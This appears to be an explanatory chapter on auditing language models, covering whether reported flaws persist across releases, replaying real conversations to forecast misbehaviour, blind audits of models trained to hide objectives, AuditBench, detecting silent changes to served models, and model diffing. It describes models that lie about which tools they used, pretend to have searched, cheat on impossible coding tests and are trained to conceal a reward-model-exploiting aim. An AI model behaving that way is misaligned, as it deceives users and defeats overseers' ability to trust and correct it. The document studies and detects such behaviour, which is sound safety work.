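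Queen and Zou classed 22 of the findings (44%) as expired, meaning that at most a fifth of the original effect remained. Another 17 (34%) had weakened, 8 (16%) persisted, and 3 (6%) had grown stronger. Most of the expired findings were failures of ability, such as miscounting letters or missing facts in the middle of long documents. In one of the original studies, from 2023, 55% of the works that ChatGPT cited in short literature reviews did not exist. When Queen and Zou gave the same prompts to recent models, the models rarely invented citations, though some still did.

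Preferences and judgements were more likely to last. All three findings that grew stronger are of this kind or close to it: judge models favour their own output, models praise what the user already prefers, and models' "random" numbers are not evenly spread. Praising what the user already prefers is a form of sycophancy. Another form, abandoning a correct answer when the user challenges it, is among the expired findings, so an auditor who had tracked only that form would have concluded that sycophancy was disappearing.

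The study doesn't establish that any particular model has lost a behaviour, because the trend covers models from many developers and a finding can count as expired while the effect remains strong in some of them. An expired effect can also still be large enough to matter to an auditor. If the effect is the share of invented citations, a fifth of the original 55% would be 11%, still a serious fault in a research assistant. The widely cited findings may also have reported unusually large effects, since striking results attract attention, and some of those effects would have shrunk on any retest.

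### Replaying real conversations

A fixed suite can be consistent and still fail to track what users experience. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts suite is made from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Williams and colleagues compared its results for four releases with the rates in ordinary ChatGPT use. For each category below, the first row gives the share of unsafe responses on the suite, and the second gives the number of unsafe responses per 100,000 in ordinary use.

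| Category | Where measured | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | Suite (%) | 11.7 | 15.9 | 2.1 | 5.7 |
| Hate | Use (per 100,000) | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | Suite (%) | 1.8 | 4.1 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| Violent wrongdoing | Use (per 100,000) | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremism | Suite (%) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Extremism | Use (per 100,000) | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 |

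The rate measured by the test suite moved in the same direction as the rate in use each time for hate, but in the opposite direction each time for violent wrongdoing. For extremism, the test suite's rate stayed at zero while the rate in use rose, fell and rose again.

The researchers instead replay real conversations through the new model before its release. They draw a random sample of user messages from recent ChatGPT traffic and keep each conversation up to that message. The new model writes the next response, and judge models score it for each known type of misbehaviour. The researchers use the share of responses that show a behaviour to forecast its rate after release. Once the model is released, the same judges score real conversations, so anyone with the data can check the forecast.

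The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excludes business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so it could miss behaviour that appears mainly when someone uploads a spreadsheet.

The researchers compared replay with Challenging Prompts on cases where the rate of a behaviour in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. Replay predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of 13 cases, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7. Replay also came close to the actual rate of lying about tools, where the model misleads the user about which tools it used. GPT-5.2 did this in 65 of every 100,000 responses. For GPT-5.4, replay forecast 198 per 100,000, and the actual rate was 207.

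Replay did less well against a simpler forecast, which carried over the previous release's rate. Before looking at the GPT-5.4 data, the researchers had predicted that replay would beat this forecast. Replay came closer in 11 of 20 categories but was no better overall on the measure they had chosen in advance. It predicted that the rate of fabricated facts would fall from 268 to 127 per 100,000, but the rate rose to 322. Many rates were similar in the two releases, which favours a forecast of no change. Replay came closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but a developer doesn't know beforehand which categories those will be.

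To find the source of the errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. Because the model and the conversations were the same, any remaining error had to come from differences between the replay setup and the live product. Those differences explained most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. Replay had forecast that it would become less common, but it was about three times as common in GPT-5.4 as in GPT-5.2. Without the errors from the setup, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold.

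Agent sessions are harder to replay because the files and services the agents acted on have since changed, and an unreleased model shouldn't be allowed to act on the live versions. The researchers had another language model simulate the tools' responses for about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some services. They then showed a judge model a real and a simulated session side by side and asked it to pick the real one. Without the extra material, the judge picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the judge did so 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

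Outside auditors can't do this with recent traffic, because developers generally can't share private conversations, as OpenAI acknowledges. The public WildChat collection is a partial substitute. Forecasts based on it were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent ChatGPT data. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave more, they were right 63.9% of the time. That is better than chance, but would be weak evidence that a particular habit had declined.

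Replay can also reveal behaviours that nobody has listed. Before measuring known behaviours, Williams and colleagues run an automated audit of the new model's responses to look for unfamiliar misbehaviour. In a retrospective check, this audit would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 came out. They describe this result, which covers one fairly common behaviour, as limited evidence. Like any random sample, a replay tends to miss very rare failures.

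### The blind auditing game

Auditors need to search more actively for behaviours that rarely appear in ordinary conversation. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes how four teams investigated a model that the company had deliberately given a hidden objective.

The objective concerned reward models, which score a chatbot's responses during RL. Anthropic invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. It trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that presented these errors as real and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model began exploiting others too, which indicated that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models. Anthropic also trained it never to admit this aim.

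After a period of open investigation, Anthropic told the teams about one of the 52 behaviours and asked them to explain its cause and list the other things the model did for the same reason. Of the four teams, only the three with access to a representative sample of the training data succeeded.

The data mattered because a small part of it described the reward models' errors. Once a team had found those documents, it could read the errors listed there or ask the model for everything it knew about them. The fastest team needed 90 minutes of one researcher's time. It gave the model a sentence about an AI with concerning behaviours and looked at which internal features became active. Anthropic later found that searching the training data for text similar in meaning to that sentence worked just as well.

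The teams also had some success by talking to the model. It rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. When auditors started its reply with the opening of a supposedly hidden scratchpad, it sometimes wrote that it should avoid mentioning reward models. Anthropic separately found that the model was less secretive when it wrote the user's side of the conversation, because it had learned to keep the secret only when writing as the assistant.

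The result is some evidence that auditors should have access to training data, but it comes from only four teams and one model. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance and warns that a small set of documents may not explain what is wrong with a real model. OpenAI's goblins, for example, came from a reward and many individually harmless responses, so no document explained them.

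### AuditBench

Human teams are expensive and can't repeat a game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues designed AuditBench for an AI investigator, which can start afresh each time. AuditBench's 56 models are versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. They cover 14 behaviours, including flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic.

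The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations in which the assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained others on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations of PRISM-4 that described the behaviour. In a March 2026 post, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that, when questioned, the models trained on conversations confessed on about 9% of test prompts and those trained on documents confessed on about 51%.

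They then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways. One was SFT on replies from which another model had removed the confession. The other was KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation), which uses the same edited replies as good examples and the original confessions as bad ones. After KTO, confession rates were about 1% and 2%. Each of the 14 behaviours was planted in two ways and hidden in two ways, which gives the 56 models.

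The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. In every run it could chat with the target and set the target's system prompt, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each model in each configuration, for a total of 11,648 runs. The March post gives a success rate of about 37% for the basic agent and above 50% for agents with the best tools. The paper's figures, given below for some configurations, are slightly different.

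| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, prefilling or user sampling, run by the agent itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target continues raw text outside the chat format. Prefilling makes the target begin its reply with chosen words, and user sampling makes it write the user's next message. Honesty steering, a white-box tool, adds a pattern associated with honest answers to the target's internal activity. The other four white-box tools did better than honesty steering, but none did as well as the three tools that used a helper model.

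User sampling was particularly good at exposing a trigger. The basic agent rarely identified the models that praised only Anthropic researchers, because nothing prompted it to claim to be one. When these models wrote the user's message, the user often claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then made the same claim and saw the model respond differently. With the helper model, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. The same approach might reveal that the flattering assistant reacts to users who call a plan their own.

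### Why good evidence often didn't help

In the table, text completion was the best tool when a helper model ran it but made no difference when the agent ran it alone. In two thirds of the runs that offered the tool, the agent never used it. When the agent prefilled the target's reply, it often used words the target would probably have written anyway. The helper model solved this by generating many varied prompts and returning all the results, so the agent no longer had to think of prompts itself.

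Some tools made the agent worse by distracting it. Agents with Petri's transcripts questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them. Half of them used their questions to pursue ideas from the transcripts, such as self-preservation, which agents without the transcripts almost never raised. Petri helped with some behaviours but not others. Agents with it identified the habit of deferring to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 without it, but they identified the habit of withholding information that might harm animals in only 37 of 64, down from 60. Honesty steering also misled agents, because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have.

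In other runs the agent saw the right evidence but misinterpreted it. One target became more excitable as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy. Another target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that fitted only the test cases. A white-box tool picked up internal features related to competitive programming, but the agent responded by asking general questions about puzzles and coding. An agent can check fairly easily whether a guess fits the evidence, but it first has to come up with the right guess.

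An auditing tool can pass a developer's test of whether its output contains the answer and still not help the auditor who uses it. This gap may narrow with better agents, and Haiku 4.5 is well behind the strongest models of late 2026.

### Why the training method mattered

How the researchers trained a model affected the audit as much as the choice of tool did. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents and taught to hide their behaviour through SFT, and in 22.2% of runs on models trained on conversations and taught to hide it through KTO. For this second group, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over basic chat, and 9 of the 12 lowered it.

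A likely reason is that a model trained on documents has learned a description of its own behaviour. When given raw text to continue, it may produce something like those documents, and the auditor can read about the behaviour there. Text completion with a helper model succeeded in more than 80% of runs on both groups of document-trained models. Training on conversations gives a model only examples of the behaviour, so it may have no description to repeat, and the auditor has to create a situation that brings the behaviour out. KTO makes this harder still by penalising confessions that the auditor might otherwise get by asking questions.

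Most accidental habits probably resemble the harder group in that the model learns them from examples, such as flattering replies that earned a thumbs-up, and not from thousands of reports describing the habit. But ordinary training doesn't usually teach a model to conceal its habits, and a habit that shows up in most replies is easy to find by chatting with the model. The basic agent reliably identified the models that flattered everyone. Sheshadri and colleagues add that they produced the behaviours they tested through narrow fine-tuning, which may leave clearer traces than gradual development over a long training run.

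Repeating an audit may not make up for a low success rate, because the agent found some behaviours in nearly every run and others almost never. If every run instead had an independent 22% chance of finding a behaviour, ten runs would find it 92% of the time. On one group of models that argued against AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with basic chat and in 15 of 16 when a helper model ran text completion. So ten more runs with a different method are likely to be more useful than ten with the same one.

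AuditBench also doesn't measure false alarms. An agent that makes ten guesses can be wrong nine times and still succeed, and it will submit ten guesses even about a model with nothing planted in it. Before acting on a guess, a developer has to turn it into a test, with prompts and a judge specific to that guess, and run the test on both the new release and the previous one. If the suspected habit appears equally often in both, it existed before retraining and persisted through it.

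## Detecting that a served model has changed

A developer comparing two releases knows which weights it is running. An outside auditor usually sends prompts to an API, a service that answers requests over the internet, and knows only the model's name. If the flattering assistant passed a test last year and fails the same test now, the auditor can't tell whether the model changed or the first test was wrong. If nobody has repeated the test, last year's result may apply to a model that is no longer available to users.

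### What a model's name refers to

Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, compare hosted models with ordinary software. A security report on a program can include its hash, a short string computed from the file that changes whenever the file does, so anyone can check whether their copy is the one in the report. A hosted model's name only routes a request to a service. That service combines weights with system prompts, document search, misuse filters, sampling settings, serving software and hardware, and the provider can change any of these without changing the name.

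They distinguish an identifier i from its referent r(i; c), the configuration that answers in a context c, such as a date, a country or a type of account. For example, the claim that an assistant flatters fewer than one user in 1,000 is "bound" if i leads to the same configuration throughout the context in which people rely on the claim. Otherwise it is "unbound". It may be true of the system that the auditor tested, but nobody can reliably return to that system to check. Testing a model before release has the same problem, since users may get a different configuration.

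*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which altered system prompts reached users of xAI's Grok. That year, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic also degraded Claude's responses for weeks before anyone noticed, affecting 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the peak. Companies that host other developers' models may store the weights at lower numerical precision (quantisation) to save money, and some resellers substitute a different model. *AgentProv* (2026) cites a survey in which 11 of 24 resold endpoints failed an identity check, including one that advertised GPT-5 but served the much smaller GLM-4-9B.

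Some providers attach identifying information to each response, but it may not help auditors detect a change. Ristea and Mavroudis studied OpenAI's "system fingerprint", a code meant to identify the configuration behind a response. They sent the same prompt to six model names over two months in 2026, with fixed settings, and collected 69,600 codes. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different codes, and no code accounted for more than 18.8% of a name's responses. Even dated names, which are supposed to refer to a fixed version, returned dozens of codes. OpenAI doesn't document exactly what the code covers, so many of these differences could be routine switches between machines that no user would notice. Even so, auditors can't use the code to establish that two tests reached the same system.

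### Comparing samples of text

Auditors can instead compare what the endpoint produces now with what it produced before. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a two-sample problem. The auditor collects several replies to each of a set of prompts on two dates, then asks whether replies from different dates differ more than replies from the same date. For one prompt, the distance is

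D = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)].

Here y and y′ are two old replies, z and z′ are two new ones, E is an average over random pairs, and k counts the positions where both replies have the same token.

Suppose every reply is a single word. The old assistant answers "Bold" 60% of the time and "Risky" 40%, while the new one answers "Bold" 20% of the time and "Risky" 80%. Two old replies match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, two new ones with probability 0.68, and an old and a new one with probability 0.44. The distance is 0.52 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.44 = 0.32. If nothing had changed, it would be zero apart from sampling noise. To estimate that noise, the auditor pools the old and new replies, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the distance. If the original distance is larger than nearly all of those from the random splits, that is evidence of a change.

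With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test had a median power, or detection rate, of 77.4% against quantisation and watermarking (hiding a statistical mark in the text). Gao and colleagues also applied it to 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models in summer 2024, at less than a dollar per audit, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published.

The test needs only text, but it can be triggered by trivial differences in formatting. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) tried it on one provider's copy of a Mistral model, and it found a difference every time. The provider was leaving out the space at the start of each reply. With the space restored, the detection rate fell to 21%.

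### Tracking token probabilities

Sampling text is an inefficient way to learn about a model's probabilities. If a token's probability rises from 60% to 61%, an auditor needs nearly 40,000 samples from each version for an 80% chance of detecting the change. Some APIs also return the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, called log-probabilities, which show the change almost directly.

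Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and request one token of output. The log-probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, partly because the server processes each request alongside other users' requests. The method therefore averages each token's log-probability over several requests and computes

S = (1/n) Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|,

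where āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the old and new averages for token i, and n is the number of tokens. The same shuffling procedure then shows whether S is larger than chance would produce.

On small open models, this method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, even though the prompt was unrelated to the training data. LoRA fine-tuning was harder to detect because it changes the weights far less. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year, against $146 for the two-sample test on text. The main obstacle is access to log-probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them.

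The researchers checked 189 endpoints hourly for parts of a period of more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, most of which they could not confirm. Lambda and Nebius, two hosting companies they contacted, declined to give details, though Nebius said it made changes regularly. None of the 37 suspected changes was on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which suggests a provider can serve a model quite consistently even if its fingerprint codes keep rotating. However, the monitoring took place before the fingerprint study, and it could have missed small changes because its threshold was high.

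### Border inputs

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues found a way to get similar sensitivity from text alone. They use border inputs, prompts for which the model's two likeliest next tokens are almost exactly tied. Before choosing a token, the model gives each candidate a score. If only two candidates matter and their scores differ by g, the model picks the higher-scoring one with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−g/T)),

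where T is the sampling temperature. With a tie, g is zero and each token appears half the time. Suppose retraining moves g to 0.05. At a temperature of 1, the favoured token's share rises only to 51.2%, which is hard to detect. At 0.01 it rises to 99.3%, so one of the two tokens practically disappears. On an ordinary prompt, where g might start at 2, the model picks the same token every time at low temperature, both before and after the change.

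To find border inputs, the auditor sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer. These inputs exist because computers round the model's scores, which creates ties that would otherwise almost never occur, and because the scores vary a little between requests. Of 131 commercial endpoints, 78% had at least one border input. The auditor records 50 answers to each of five such prompts as a baseline, and each later check needs three answers per prompt. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

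In a 23-day trial on 53 endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues found eight lasting changes. The hosting company Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, a redirect of requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. The method fails when the API hides the model's reasoning, because the auditor can't see the first token. It may also need new border inputs after each change, since the old ones may no longer produce ties.

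### Checking against a trusted copy

Comparing an endpoint with its own past doesn't help if it was serving the wrong model from the start. *KBF* (2026) adds that resellers change their backends so often that past behaviour is a poor baseline. For open-weight models, the auditor can run a trusted copy and use that as the reference.

The rank-based uniformity test from Zhu and colleagues takes one reply from the API and 100 from the trusted copy for each prompt. It scores a reply by how far down the trusted copy's list of likely next tokens each of its tokens stood, taking the logarithm of each rank and averaging. It then finds the position of the API's score among the other 100:

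r = (number of lower scores + U × number of equal scores) / 100,

where U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the two models are the same, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Over 100 prompts, a cluster of values near one end is evidence that they differ.

The test needs only one API call per prompt and can use ordinary user questions, so a dishonest provider would struggle to recognise the test's questions and send them to the genuine model. The test reliably detected hidden system prompts meant to disable a model's safety training, and it detected fine-tuning within one pass through 500 examples. It often missed weights stored with 8 bits per number, as did the other tests Zhu and colleagues tried. Auditors of a closed model such as GPT-4.1 can't use it because they have no trusted copy of the model.

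### Fingerprints from a fixed set of prompts

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses the same prompts for every endpoint, which allows comparison across providers as well as dates. Each fingerprint takes 800 requests for very short replies. The monitor converts each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, and compares the old and new embeddings for each prompt using a distance similar to D. It repeats this every few hours and declares a change once the accumulated evidence is strong enough.

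In controlled trials, a switch of model, version, serving software or numerical precision triggered an alarm at the next fingerprint. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 fingerprints to detect. When the researchers monitored several companies serving the open model Kimi K2 in November 2025, the developer's endpoint never triggered an alarm, while nearly every fingerprint of DeepInfra's did. An alarm at another host, Parasail, occurred because a machine had failed and the company had moved the model to another hardware provider.

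### What an alarm leaves open

All these methods can detect that something changed, but not whether a given behaviour did. An alarm about the flattering assistant could come from new hardware, as at Parasail, or from retraining that doubled its flattery. High sensitivity can make this problem worse. Gao and colleagues could tell from a model's continuations of Wikipedia passages that it had been trained on computer code. If almost any training affects almost every output, a change in the assistant's response to "x" is very weak evidence of a change in how it responds to business plans.

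The absence of an alarm is more informative, particularly with log-probabilities, because most retraining would cause one. But monitoring could miss a new filter that blocks only certain requests, since the filter needn't affect the answer to "x". A provider that recognises the monitoring prompt could also keep sending it to the old model.

Switching off a model's reasoning can also change its behaviour. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned a Qwen model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three quarters of the training advice was harmful. Without reasoning, the same weights produced steadily worse answers as the harmful share grew. Providers and customers often shorten or disable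 reasoning to save money, so a change of setting could expose a behaviour that earlier tests missed.

After an alarm, the auditor has to rerun the original behavioural test or use methods that describe what changed. Monitoring mainly helps the auditor decide when to do so.

Ristea and Mavroudis also describe attestation, which establishes a model's identity without statistics. The provider runs the model on protected hardware that signs each response and ties the signature to the exact weights and settings. Any change to the weights or settings then alters the report that comes with the signature. Attestation needs the provider's cooperation, as well as infrastructure that commercial AI services don't yet have. It also wouldn't show how a change affected the model's behaviour.

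### A fairness audit repeated over 13 months

Few researchers have repeated a full behavioural audit after the audited models changed. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, did so with models from five providers and 248,400 API calls. Each model played a venture capitalist and decided whether to invest in a start-up, and how much. The pitch, for a language-learning tool, stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied. The study used 36 names, chosen to signal gender and origin, with three elite universities (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) and three non-elite ones (Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology). Each of the 216 combinations ran 25 times, giving 5,400 calls per model.

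The rounds took place in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026. By the second round, GPT-4.1 was the only one of the four original models still available under the same name and through the same service. The main measure was the premium for elite founders, in standard deviations of the amount invested. Facchini claims only that this premium is large enough to track, not that it is unfair.

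GPT-4.1's premium fell from 0.47 to 0.37 over the year, or from about €17,000 to €13,000. A premium of 0.30 for French names over White American ones disappeared, and penalties for Chinese and British universities shrank. Together, the audit's nine effects changed by more than chance would explain (p = 0.005). But when Facchini treated the 36 names as the units of analysis and corrected for nine comparisons, no single change was significant. Five weeks later, GPT-4.1's premium was 0.38, almost the same as in September.

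The prompts were identical in both years, so they can't explain the difference. The 2025 data is the weaker part of the comparison because it has no record of which model answered. For GPT-4.1, the only evidence of which model answered is the code that made the requests.

The other providers' original models could only be compared with their successors:

| Provider | Original, September 2025 | 2026 model, September 2026 | Same name, October 2026 |
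|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1: 0.47 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 0.42 | Gemini 3.7 Flash: 0.41 | Replaced by Gemini 3.8 Flash: 0.61 |
| DeepSeek | V3.1: 0.24 | V4 Pro: 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Mistral | Large 2411: 0.23 | Large 2512: 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Anthropic | Not tested | Claude Fable 5.1: 0.71 | 0.88 |

Every model favoured elite founders in every round, but the form of the bias could change. DeepSeek's old model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and, among the founders it funded, gave elite ones about €30,000 more. Its successor funded elite founders 33 points more often but gave them only about €9,000 more. An auditor who measured only the amounts given to funded founders would have reported a large improvement. Mistral's increase is also misleading. Its gap in euros fell slightly, but the amounts varied much less overall, so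 the gap was larger in standard deviations.

In October, Facchini also tried six pitches on each of six models. The premium was positive in 35 of the 36 combinations and statistically significant in 33. The three results that weren't significant all came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

Facchini then read what the providers and Together AI, which hosted the DeepSeek models, promised about changes. The stated notice before retiring a standard model ranged from none at Google to 60 days at Anthropic and six months at OpenAI and Mistral. For the models in the study, OpenAI and Mistral each gave about three months instead of the usual six. No contract guaranteed a stable model. When Google redirected requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 in October 2026, it announced this in a changelog but not in the model's responses.

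### Does the bias belong to the class and the evidence to one model?

Facchini explains these results with a theory of "evidence anchoring". A whole class of models can share a bias, perhaps because they learned from similar text, so the bias can outlast any one of them. But an audit result applies only to the model the auditor tested, and if someone else controls that model, the result can become outdated without the auditor knowing.

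The elite premium fits the first half of the theory well, since models from five developers shared it. But Facchini chose this premium for the test partly because it was large and present in every model, and developed the theory after collecting the first two rounds of data. The premium's persistence is therefore weak evidence that biases in general persist. The premium for French names, if it was real, disappeared from GPT-4.1 within a year. The study also doesn't test the proposed cause. Text about investors who reward elite degrees may well explain the elite premium, but Facchini didn't remove such text from training to check.

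The second half is better supported for successors than for models that kept the same name. The prediction that a successor's effects will differ in some way is easily met, because 5,400 calls per model can reveal small differences in any of nine effects. DeepSeek's shift from amounts to funding decisions between V3.1 and V4 is more persuasive, although the two were tested a year apart. GPT-4.1's change is hard to interpret without knowing how much a model varies between runs. Claude Fable 5.1's premium rose by 0.17 in five weeks under one name, more than GPT-4.1's fell in a year. GPT-4.1's premium barely moved in those five weeks, which suggests that its change over the year was real, but one repeat per model isn't enough to confirm this. An hourly record of GPT-4.1's log-probabilities might have shown whether and when its outputs shifted.

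The theory's division between one model and a whole class also leaves out habits particular to one developer's models. Another developer's model would probably not have shared OpenAI's goblins, for example. An auditor who found such a habit in an old release would have good reason to look for it in the successor, but would have to measure its rate again.

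## Comparing two versions to find what changed

Model diffing looks for any differences between two models' answers or internals, so it can find habits that nobody thought to test for. Programmers similarly review the lines that changed in a program instead of rereading all of it. Fine-tuning uses far less computing power than pretraining and probably changes the model much less, so the difference should be easier to study than the whole model.

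Comparing two versions of a model can miss behaviours that persist through retraining, because a behaviour both versions share isn't a difference between them. How much this matters depends on what each method subtracts from what.

### Describing differences between answers

The simplest method needs only the two models' answers. Kempf and colleagues gave both models the same 1,000 WildChat prompts, and for each prompt a language model listed how the two answers differed. Their program grouped similar differences into clusters, and a language model summarised each cluster as a hypothesis, such as "the new version uses more tables". The program attributed each behaviour to the model that showed it in most of the cluster's differences.

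To test each hypothesis, the researchers used 500 new prompts. A judge model decided whether the habit was stronger in one answer, in the other or in neither. If it found the habit stronger in the predicted model R times and in the other model W times, then

frequency = (R + W) / 500 and accuracy = R / (R + W).

One of the models compared was a version of Qwen fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The hypothesis that it gave harmful advice applied to only about 17 of the 500 pairs (a frequency of 3.4%), but it correctly identified the model in all of them (an accuracy of 100%). A single combined score would have hidden this pattern, which is typical of a rare but real behaviour.

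Kempf and colleagues also compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found changes that Google had not documented. The share of answers containing a table rose from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share containing typeset equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1%.

A more elaborate method, run on the same answers, uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. A third model with a sparse autoencoder processes both sets of answers, and the method picks out the features whose frequency differs most. The two methods' hypotheses scored about the same on accuracy, frequency and interest, but the simple method's were easier to use. For example, where the simple method reported more tables, the feature-based method reported more vertical bars and hyphens.

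Both methods missed the planted habit in the model trained to assume that its user was a woman. Most of the differences they reported instead were real side effects of the fine-tuning, which had made the model's answers shorter and less detailed.

### Letting an agent choose the prompts

A fixed set of prompts may never bring out a rare difference. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes an agent that writes its own prompts. It has ten turns to question both models and can request up to five answers to each prompt. The researchers instruct it to assume the models are identical until it has strong evidence otherwise. They ran it 50 times on each pair of models, with a different starting prompt each time.

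Some of the findings are habits a developer would want to know about. When Gemini 2.5 Pro refused a request about weapons, it often added suicide helpline numbers, whereas Gemini 3 Pro did this only if the user had mentioned self-harm. When asked for a short story about someone brave in a given profession, Gemini 3 Flash always made the hero a man and often named him Elias Thorne, while Gemini 2.5 Flash varied both the name and the gender.

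The team checked for false alarms by giving the agent two copies of the same model. The agent seldom reported a difference. They also used hidden instructions to plant behaviours, such as replying in French whenever the prompt was under 30 words. The agent was generally better at naming the behaviour than at working out what triggered it.

On subtler behaviours, the agent that could compare both models almost always did better than the agent that saw only one. For example, one planted behaviour switched the model's usual Python indentation from four spaces to two, or from two to four. An agent that sees only one model has no reason to find two-space indentation odd.

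It also missed the gender assumption and reported shorter answers and other side effects. Google DeepMind attributes this to the model organism, because the fine-tuning had caused changes that were more noticeable than the intended one. Real retraining also changes many things at once, so an auditor should expect the same difficulty.

### Comparing next-token scores

Answers reveal only the tokens that a model chose, but training can also raise a token's score without making the model write it. In *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026), the researchers look for tokens whose scores rise again and again. For a token v and a piece of text x, they compute

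Δ(v, x) = new model's score for v after x − old model's score for v after x.

They do this at the first 30 positions of each of 1,000 ordinary web texts. At each position they list the 100 tokens whose scores rose most, then rank all tokens by how often each appears in these lists.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a token would appear on the list by chance at about 0.1% of positions, or 30 times in all. If "chocolate" appears 3,000 times, in texts about football and local politics, training has probably taught the model something about chocolate, even if the model never wrote the word.

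The researchers tried this on an open copy of Anthropic's model with 52 planted beliefs about what reward models prefer. The top tokens related to at least a third of these beliefs. They included "chocolate", which matched the belief that reward models like recipes with chocolate, and "Kotlin", a programming language that features in another belief. For Spanish and multilingual texts, they included names of colours, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish.

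That is impressive for one automatic pass, but the researchers had the list of beliefs when they matched tokens to it. An auditor without the list would see "aluminum", "copper" and "calcium" and still have to work out that the model tends to add atomic numbers. The auditor could use the tokens to choose which subjects to ask the model about.

The comparison requires both models' scores for every token in the vocabulary, and both models must divide text into the same tokens. Developers and anyone working with open-weight models can get these scores, but outsiders using a commercial API usually can't.

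Score differences can also steer what the model writes. As Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, writes the rule out, each token gets the score

new score + α × (new score − old score),

where a larger α exaggerates whatever training changed. If training raised a token's score from 1 to 1.5, an α of 4 takes it to 3.5. Too large an α produces nonsense, because it exaggerates changes in style and formatting as well. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) uses a related form of amplification on models trained to believe false facts. It recovered the facts word for word, including specific numbers and names.

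### Reading the average internal difference

The next method looks inside the models. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, call it the Activation Difference Lens. They run both models on 10,000 random web texts and record the activations at a middle layer for the first five tokens. For each position j, they compute

δ_j = average over texts of (new model's activation at j − old model's activation at j).

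Anything that depends on the particular text tends to average out. What remains is a constant shift, present whatever the model is reading.

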